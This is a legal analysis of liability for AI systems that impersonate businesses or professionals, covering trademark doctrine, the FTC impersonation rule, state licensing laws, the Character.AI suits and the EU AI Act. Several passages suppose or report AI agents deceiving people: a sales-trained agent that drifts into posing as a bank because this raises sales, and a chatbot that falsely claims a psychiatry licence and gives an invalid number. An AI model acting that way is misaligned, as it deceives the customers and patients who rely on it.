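*Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) traces the American law on helping others infringe trademarks to two cases about suppliers and the shops they sold to. In the first, a drug salesman persuaded pharmacists to fill prescriptions for Coco-Quinine with his own firm's Quin-Coco, and the firm was held liable. In the second, Coca-Cola sued a rival in 1946 because some bars served the rival's cola to customers who had ordered Coke. The rival was not liable, because a supplier doesn't have to refuse every customer who might cheat.

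In Inwood v. Ives (1982), the Supreme Court addressed when a manufacturer is liable for pharmacists' mislabelling of its drugs. Ives sold a drug called Cyclospasmol in coloured capsules. Generic manufacturers copied the colours, and some pharmacists put the generics in bottles labelled Cyclospasmol. The Court said a manufacturer is liable if it intentionally induces such mislabelling, or if it keeps supplying a pharmacist whom it "knows or has reason to know" is doing it.

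Judges have disagreed about the phrase "reason to know" ever since. In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), Tiffany argued that eBay knew people sold counterfeit Tiffany silver on its site. The Second Circuit held that this general knowledge was not enough. To be liable, eBay had to know about particular listings or sellers and fail to act, and it had removed the listings Tiffany reported. But a company can't avoid liability by deliberately avoiding finding out. Other courts have been stricter, holding owners of flea markets and shopping malls liable because they knew counterfeits were common on their premises and did little about it.

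Any company with a popular chatbot knows that some customers use it for fraud. Under the Tiffany rule, that general knowledge doesn't make the company liable. But if Aldermoor Bank writes to say that a particular account is running a fake Aldermoor help desk, and the company reads the letter and keeps serving the account, it faces a serious risk of liability.

This works only if the developer can cut off access to its model. A developer that has published its model's weights can't take them back from a fraudster who has already downloaded them, so a letter from the bank would achieve little. Oddly, the developer that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can stop abuse, has the greater legal exposure.

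### What Cox may change

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* greatly reduced the risk of copyright liability for those who help others infringe. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying accounts linked to illegal copying. Sony said that in that time Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

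The Court rejected the contributory claim. Justice Thomas wrote that a service provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that knowing about the infringement and doing nothing is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial legitimate use.

The Cox opinion doesn't mention Inwood, which therefore still binds lower courts. But Bernstein and colleagues doubt that the difference between copyright and trademark law can last. Judges developed both doctrines from the same common law, and in 1984 the Supreme Court described the trademark version as the narrower one, but after Cox it is the wider. Justin Hughes, a law professor, said in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* that the justices had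 "completely thrown out of sync copyright and trademark law".

In July 2026, a federal judge in Washington dismissed a trademark claim against an accused infringer's landlord in Pepaj v. Barcode. The judge remarked that the plaintiffs had not come close to meeting the Cox standard, though there was no need to decide whether it applied.

If it does apply, Aldermoor's letter matters much less. A general chatbot has many legitimate uses, so the bank would have to prove that the company had encouraged the fraud. Bernstein and colleagues mention a more cautious reading, on which knowing about a specific infringer and doing nothing at all could sometimes count as encouragement. That reading would help banks, but it is hard to reconcile with the 32 subscribers.

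But Cox doesn't protect a company that is itself the infringer. Unlike an internet provider, which carries whatever its subscribers send, a chatbot company has software that composes the message. AI companies now have a strong reason to describe every output as the user's own act, though Stability lost on that argument.

### Instruments of fraud

English courts have a rule aimed at people who equip others to deceive. In British Telecommunications v One in a Million (1998), two dealers had registered web addresses such as marksandspencer.com and bt.org without the companies' consent. They hadn't built websites there but hoped to sell the addresses, and had offered burgerking.co.uk to Burger King for £25,000.

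The Court of Appeal ruled against the defendants. Lord Justice Aldous held that registering marksandspencer.com was itself passing off, because anyone who looked up the owner would assume a connection with the shop. He also held that the addresses were instruments of fraud. A name qualifies as one if every realistic use of it would deceive people. If the name could have an honest use, the judge considers what the defendant intended and the surrounding circumstances.

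A general language model is not an instrument of fraud under this test, because almost everything people do with it is honest. A ready-made chatbot called "Aldermoor Bank Card Support", offered for sale by someone with no link to the bank, is almost certainly one, so Aldermoor could stop the seller before any customer saw the chatbot.

A copy of the bank's login page is a harder case. If a coding tool produces one on request, the company behind the tool has arguably supplied the user with an instrument of fraud, and Aldous did not require a supplier to have bad intentions when the thing supplied is bound to deceive. The company's best reply is that a copied page deceives nobody until someone publishes it at a plausible address, and that banks' own developers and security trainers also make such copies. That should be enough if the tool copies any page, unless the company advertised it for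 copying banks' pages.

Outside this rule, English law is fairly lenient towards people who help someone else commit a wrong. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that two company directors could be jointly liable for their company's trade mark infringement only if they knew the essential facts that made it wrongful, although the company was liable without such knowledge.

### Three ways to become Aldermoor Bank

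The sentence "this is Aldermoor Bank" can reach a customer by different routes. The likely results are broadly the same in both countries, assuming American courts continue to follow Inwood.

| How it happens | User | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster makes a general chatbot write to customers as the bank | Liable | Safe until it learns of this user and carries on | Safe until it learns of this user and carries on |
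| A support company tells its agent to pose as the bank | The victim | Liable | Safe until it learns of this operator and carries on |
| The support company's agent poses as the bank unprompted | The victim | Probably liable | Uncertain |

When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to customers, the chatbot company could still face an argument based on Getty, because its software wrote the words. But the fraudster asked for exactly those words and sent them out in a separate business. The customers had no dealings with the chatbot company, so the message was not its commercial communication in the way that a watermarked picture was Stability's.

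A support company that instructs its agent to pose as the bank is in the same position as the telesales firms that Sky sued over their scripts. The developer may also know about the impersonation, because the operator's standing instructions often pass through the developer's servers with every request. If an automatic filter flags "say you are Aldermoor Bank" and no employee reviews the flag, a court would have to decide whether the developer knew. Ignoring the flag would look like deliberate blindness under Tiffany, but it probably wouldn't matter under Cox.

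When the agent starts posing as the bank without instructions, the rules on helping someone else infringe don't apply, because the only other person in the conversation is the customer who was deceived. Either one of the companies is a direct infringer or nobody is. The operator is the obvious candidate, since it offered the agent to the public under its own arrangements and took the customer's £20, and it can't plead ignorance.

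The bank might also sue the developer, citing Smith's finding about people who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers. But in that case no other business stood between Stability and the person who saw the watermark, whereas here the operator set the agent up and may have trained it further. A judge would probably hold the operator liable and leave the two companies to argue over who pays under their contract. That could change if the bank showed that the same model did the same thing for many operators, which would suggest that the cause was the original training, which only the developer controls.

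### Whose good faith?

American courts that find bad faith nearly always find confusion too, so it matters whose state of mind the judge examines under the good faith factor.

Intent is simple enough to assess if a person chose the words. The support company's standing instructions would be evidence of it, just like the advertising agency's request that Ula Hedwig sound as much as possible like Bette Midler. If nobody chose the words, the model's reasoning can't supply the bad faith, because the factor concerns the defendant and the software isn't one. Some lawyers will be tempted to look for intent there anyway, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A transcript might include a line such as "the customer will trust me more if I say I am the bank", but that would only help to explain why the false claim appeared.

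The judge should look at what people at the company decided, and when. Suppose the operator trains its agent on which conversations end in a sale, and the agent drifts into speaking as the bank because more customers then pay. On the first day nobody has done anything dishonest. A month later a manager sees that sales have doubled, reads some transcripts, finds out why and leaves the agent running. A court could fairly call that bad faith, even though the manager didn't write the words. Stability, by contrast, had tried to filter the watermarks out. If nobody read the transcripts, the operator was careless but did not act in bad faith, and the factor should be neutral.

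Sales records may show that the sales-trained agent deceived customers, even if nobody meant it to. If training favoured the false claim because it increased sales, the claim influenced customers, and the records are better evidence of that than a guess about anyone's intentions.

Intent also affects how much an infringer owes. Since a 2020 Supreme Court decision, an American trademark owner can claim the infringer's profits without proving that the infringement was wilful, but wilfulness is still a very important consideration. An operator that fixes its agent promptly after the bank's first letter should therefore pay less than one that waits.

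### Google and the Outsider Enterprise

In June 2026 Google sued the "Outsider Enterprise", a China-based group that it says sells fraudsters the means to pose as trusted companies. The group coordinates through Telegram and distributes phishing kits, which are software for sending fake texts and building the fake websites they link to. *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit* (Brittain) reports that the kit mimics hundreds of trusted sites and, according to the complaint, comes with step-by-step instructions for generating more with AI tools, including Google's Gemini. Prices started at $88 a week, according to *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026).

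Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* reports hundreds of thousands of victims and losses in the millions of dollars. It links 9,000 fake websites to the group and says the group sent Android users 2.5 million messages with links to such sites over two weeks in May. Users flagged 55,000 spam texts in the same period. These figures come from a plaintiff and cover the whole operation, so they don't show how much of it depended on AI.

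If the allegations are true, the kit's makers would be liable under every rule on helpers, even if their customers had sent every text. Encouraging infringement, as they allegedly did, satisfies both Inwood and Cox, and a kit built to imitate other companies' websites has no significant legitimate use. In England the kit would be an instrument of fraud.

Although Google is the plaintiff, a company whose website the fraudsters copied might argue that Google is itself liable, because they used Gemini. Google would have good answers, since Gemini has many honest uses, Google did not encourage this one, and according to FindLaw it has added safeguards since discovering the misuse. But under Inwood its defence would depend on what it did once it knew which accounts were responsible, so cutting them off and suing their owners helped protect Google as well as the public.

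Google claims infringement of its registered marks, unfair competition and false advertising, along with violations of the federal racketeering statute based on wire fraud. Google can enforce only its own marks, but the group imitates many brands. The racketeering claims are useful because they can also cover texts that pose as a toll service or a bank, provided Google shows that the scheme injured its own business.

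Establishing who was responsible has not made the defendants easier to reach. FindLaw notes that the complaint identifies most of them only by their Telegram handles. Later in June a New York federal judge barred the group's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for text message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. People in China who already hide their names are unlikely to obey. The order may do more good if Google sends it, with the account details, to the companies that run the other AI tools, because they would then know which customers were involved.

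## What do laws that ban impersonation outright require instead?

Google could enforce only its own trademarks against the makers of the phishing kit, but a regulator can act no matter who owns the name. Since 1 April 2024, an FTC rule, 16 CFR Part 461, has prohibited the false claim of identity itself.

The rule forbids anyone to "materially and falsely pose as" a business, a government body or an officer of either. It also bars anyone from materially misrepresenting an affiliation with them, including endorsement or sponsorship by them. It covers implied as well as direct claims, as long as they are in or affect commerce. Non-profits count as businesses. Employees and agents count as officers, so someone who phones a bank's customers in a clone of its chief executive's voice is posing as an officer of the bank.

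"Falsely" means that a claim must be untrue to break the rule, so a bank's own agent may say "this is your bank" but a stranger's may not. "Materially" means that the claim is likely to affect someone's choice of goods or services, or conduct regarding them. The FTC added "materially" late in the drafting. In the Federal Register (2024), it describes an objection from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a non-profit, that the draft would have made it illegal to go to a Halloween party as a Microsoft executive. The FTC replied that the final rule does not cover costumes, political speech or anything else with no bearing on a commercial transaction.

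The FTC also listed examples of banned conduct. One is a website at "rnicrosoft.com", where the first two letters look like an m. Another is a caller who claims to be from "card member services", which implies a business without naming it. The rule therefore covers calls in which a trademark judge would have no mark to compare.

### Enforcement

Only the FTC can enforce the rule, so deceived customers and imitated businesses cannot sue under it, although businesses keep their trademark claims. The US Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office both supported the rule because they had no power of their own to stop people posing as them. The UK Intellectual Property Office had been able to rely on the tort of passing off.

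Posing as a business to get money was already a deceptive practice under section 5 of the FTC Act. The rule mainly changed how the FTC recovers that money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its usual route to refunds, leaving a slower one that could take two sets of proceedings. When someone breaks a rule, the FTC can go straight to federal court and seek refunds whatever the violator knew. To get civil penalties, which run to $53,088 per violation, it must show that the violator knew, or in the circumstances should be taken to have known, that the rule prohibited the conduct. If a support company's agent began speaking as a bank without the company's knowledge, the company might have to repay its customers for the whole period but pay penalties only for the time after a manager had read the transcripts.

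The FTC brought five cases in the first year and named four of them. Two were against student-loan schemes, including Superior Servicing, which allegedly posed as an affiliate of the Department of Education and took millions of dollars from borrowers. The other two named cases were against a business-opportunity seller and a collector of debts that did not exist. The FTC later brought a case with Nevada over letters and calls that mimicked the tax authority, according to *FTC and Nevada AG Crack Down on Deceptive Tax Debt Relief Scams* from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. Another case concerned advertisements that impersonated healthcare providers. GALA's *Lead Generation Scams in Healthcare* cites it as a sign that the present FTC will use its existing rules aggressively even if it makes few new ones. People ran the scheme and chose the words in all of these cases, and the FTC has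 yet to test the rule on an AI system that made up its own identity.

### How many people must the claim mislead?

The rule is not quite a flat ban. According to the FTC, a court must still find a claim that misleads "consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances" about something material. This is the FTC's general test for deception, set out in a 1983 policy statement.

Under this test, a claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In a 1973 case about tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if 15%, or even 10%, of buyers were misled. In a trademark case, a survey result that low helps only if the other evidence is good. But the FTC does not protect people from every foolish reading. In a 1963 decision, it said that selling "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few misguided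 people might believe it all comes from Denmark.

If a seller aims a claim at a particular group, such as children or older people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. This protects some people whom the average consumer test leaves out, but it might not have helped the New Jersey man who set out to meet Meta's chatbot, because Meta had not aimed the character at people with cognitive problems.

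The practical difference from trademark law is how the FTC proves its case. It presumes that an explicit claim conveys its literal meaning and matters to customers. If an agent falsely writes "I am calling from Aldermoor Bank," the FTC doesn't need to survey the bank's customers. A survey becomes useful only when the claim is implied and its meaning is open to argument, as with the Aldermoor agent that offers to get the card working and never says whose agent it is.

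| | Trademark confusion in the US | FTC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The owner of the mark | The FTC |
| What the defendant imitated | A valid mark | Any business, non-profit or government body, with or without a mark |
| What people believe | An appreciable number are likely to be mistaken about source or sponsorship | The claim is false and likely to mislead reasonable consumers |
| Effect on their decisions | Not a separate requirement | The claim must be likely to affect what they buy or do |
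| Defendant's state of mind | Not required, though bad faith helps the owner | Irrelevant to refunds; penalties require knowledge |

Only the requirement in the fourth row makes the FTC's task harder than a trademark owner's, and an impersonator who is after money or passwords will nearly always meet it. It would matter more for Cohere's invented Guardian article. The FTC could argue that the false byline implied an affiliation with the newspaper, and that this was material because it could divert readers from it. Cohere could answer that a false byline on a free answer sells nothing. Both positions are arguable, and the FTC would be more likely to spend its time on student-loan fraud.

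### The proposal that stalled

The rule doesn't cover impersonation of private individuals. A caller who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money doesn't break it, because the grandson is neither a business nor an officer of one. On the day it finalised the rule, the FTC proposed adding a ban on impersonating individuals, citing AI deepfakes as a reason.

The FTC also asked for comments on holding a company, "such as an AI platform", liable for supplying goods or services that it knows or has reason to know people are using to impersonate others. An earlier draft had covered suppliers without mentioning knowledge. Telephone, cable and technology companies objected that it could apply to firms that did not know what their customers were doing, and the FTC dropped that version from the final rule. The phrase "reason to know" resembles the Inwood test for helping others infringe trademarks.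 If the Cox decision ends up narrowing Inwood, the proposed clause would have covered AI companies that trademark owners could no longer hold liable.

The FTC gave notice of a hearing on the proposal in late December 2024, weeks before the change of administration, and has adopted neither part. In a 2026 statement of its plans, it criticized "overactive rulemaking" under the previous administration and promised to focus on enforcing existing laws. The FTC can still sue a supplier under section 5, as it did in 2018 over a website that sold convincing fake financial documents, but it says it has rarely done so in impersonation cases.

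### Chatbots that claim a licence

The rule also doesn't cover a chatbot that calls itself a registered nurse, unless it claims to work for a particular hospital. But states have long reserved professional titles for licence holders, and some are now applying those laws to software.

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends the existing bans on using a health professional's title without a licence to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the title in its advertising or operation. It also prohibits any wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. The boards that license doctors, nurses and therapists enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. A board needs to find the term in the chat or the advertisement, but doesn't have to show that any patient believed it.

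Other laws restrict the service as well as the title. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois, for example, doesn't let anyone offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Such a ban covers even a chatbot that says it is a machine, so it isn't really a law against impersonation. Legislators worried only about false credentials can protect patients with a law that restricts only the title, and leave people free to use chatbots that don't claim credentials.

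### The actions against Character.AI

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users invent characters for other users to talk to. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters when Pennsylvania sued the company on 1 May 2026.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it replied, "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had studied at Imperial College London and was registered in Britain. When he asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania,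 it said yes and gave an invalid licence number.

Pennsylvania accuses Character.AI of practising medicine without a licence and is seeking a preliminary injunction, according to the Commonwealth's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone in particular. The state therefore avoids most of the difficulty that the newspapers face in their case against Cohere. It doesn't matter that the investigator knew Emilie was software, because the state is not trying to show that he was confused.

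It still matters how the chatbot came to make its claim. In June, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reported that characters on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. Where a site had no ready-made doctor, the reporter created one by typing in a description. A user who asks for a pretend doctor is in much the same position as someone who asks an image generator for a Chanel handbag. Emilie is a stronger example because the character was publicly available and had already had about 45,500 interactions, though that figure doesn't show how many users asked for a diagnosis or believed the answer.

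Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January. The complaint is mainly about sexual content and self-harm, but it also alleges that characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors gave mental health advice to minors. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), published on 7 December, found no court ruling on the claims.

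The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) scheduled an auction for 1 December and a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, with Disney as the opening bidder for some of the assets. Bankruptcy stopped the voice actors' suit against Lovo, but federal law lets a state continue a case enforcing its regulatory powers, although it can't collect a money judgment in the ordinary way. The greater difficulty is that the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims. Forty attorneys general have filed a notice in the case, and the Illinois Attorney General warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. A buyer that kept Emilie online would at least be subject to the licensing laws for its own conduct from the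 first day.

### Disclosing the machine

The European Union has mostly chosen to require disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains several duties, three of which bear on impersonation:

- Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the first interaction begins.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Under a deal that EU legislators reached in May 2026, systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply.
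- Businesses that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. For evidently satirical or fictional works, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

A company that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large firm, whichever is higher). The first duty does not apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This is the average-consumer standard again, so a regulator could still have to argue about what ordinary people would notice.

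Article 50 mainly keeps people from mistaking a machine for a human, and does much less to keep them from mistaking one organisation for another. Suppose a stranger's agent opens a chat with "Hello, I'm Aldermoor Bank's AI assistant." The operator has met the first duty, because the customer now knows she is talking to software. She still types in her date of birth, because she trusts the bank's name. The disclosure may even make the lie more convincing, since she would expect a modern bank to have an AI assistant. To act against the false name, the bank would need trademark law, and a regulator would need the EU's general rules against misleading consumers.

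The Act's deepfake duty comes closer, because it covers content that resembles an existing person or organisation and would falsely appear authentic. But it applies to images, audio and video, not written chat, and a fraudster who is already breaking several laws will not label the content.

### Parody, role-play and free speech

A ban on false claims of identity is quicker and cheaper to apply than a confusion test. An official can check whether Emilie holds a licence in minutes, whereas an expert needs weeks to design and run a survey. The ban also protects a small tax office or a profession that has no mark. However, a confusion test leaves alone false statements that fool nobody, without needing a drafted exception. An actor who says "I'm a doctor" on television makes a false claim to a licence, and a law that prohibited those words everywhere would be absurd.

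The FTC rule excludes most parody because it covers only material impersonation in commerce. Role-play with a chatbot is harder, because the same conversation can be a game for one user and a consultation for another. Character.AI displays a notice that its characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. That notice might well defeat a trademark claim, as a parody label might for Meta's celebrity chatbots. It is a weaker defense under a licensing law, and it should be. Someone who describes symptoms and then asks whether the doctor is licensed in Pennsylvania may have stopped playing. A sensible rule would let the character be a psychiatrist in a story but require the software to drop the role when a user sincerely asks about credentials or treatment. Developers would sometimes misjudge who was sincere, but interrupting a game by mistake does far less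 harm than prescribing by mistake.

American defendants will also rely on the First Amendment. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law under which a man had been prosecuted for falsely telling a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. It did so because speech does not lose its protection merely by being false. An AI company could make the same argument against a law that prohibits its chatbot from claiming to be a nurse. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage of the case that Character.AI's output was speech.

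In Alvarez, the justices who struck down the law against lying about military medals distinguished it from laws against posing as a government officer. Justice Breyer, whose vote was needed for the result, explained that impersonation laws usually target acts, not just words, and may require that the impersonation led someone to do something. He thought trademark law was perhaps the closest comparison to the medal law, and that requiring proof of likely confusion helps ensure that real harm will follow. On that reasoning, the confusion test is also a constitutional safeguard, and a law that drops it needs another one. The FTC rule requires materiality, and the Supreme Court has long allowed governments to ban misleading commercial messages.

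Tradition supports licensing laws. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports a ruling that New Jersey may require out-of-state doctors to get a local licence before they treat its residents by video, and that the rule does not face strict First Amendment scrutiny. The ruling helps Pennsylvania, but the doctors in that case were real, and Character.AI will say that its own are fictional. A law that punished the use of a title alone, in any setting, would be the easiest to attack.

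The federal crime of false personation, 18 U.S.C. 912, is an example of a narrowly written ban. It applies to anyone who pretends to be a federal officer or employee and then either acts as one or uses the pretence to demand or obtain something of value. The maximum sentence is three years. After Alvarez, a federal appeals court upheld the law in the case of a man who had posed as a US marshal in a cinema. A prosecutor doesn't need a survey or proof that anyone was fooled, because using the pretence to demand money is enough.

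The prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant knew of the pretence. A fraudster who has an AI agent phone people as a tax inspector and demand payment could be convicted on the evidence of a single call. If a company's debt-collection agent claimed to be a tax inspector unprompted, and nobody at the company knew, a jury should acquit the company. The FTC could still sue the company under its rule and, on the lower civil standard of proof, recover the money the agent had collected.
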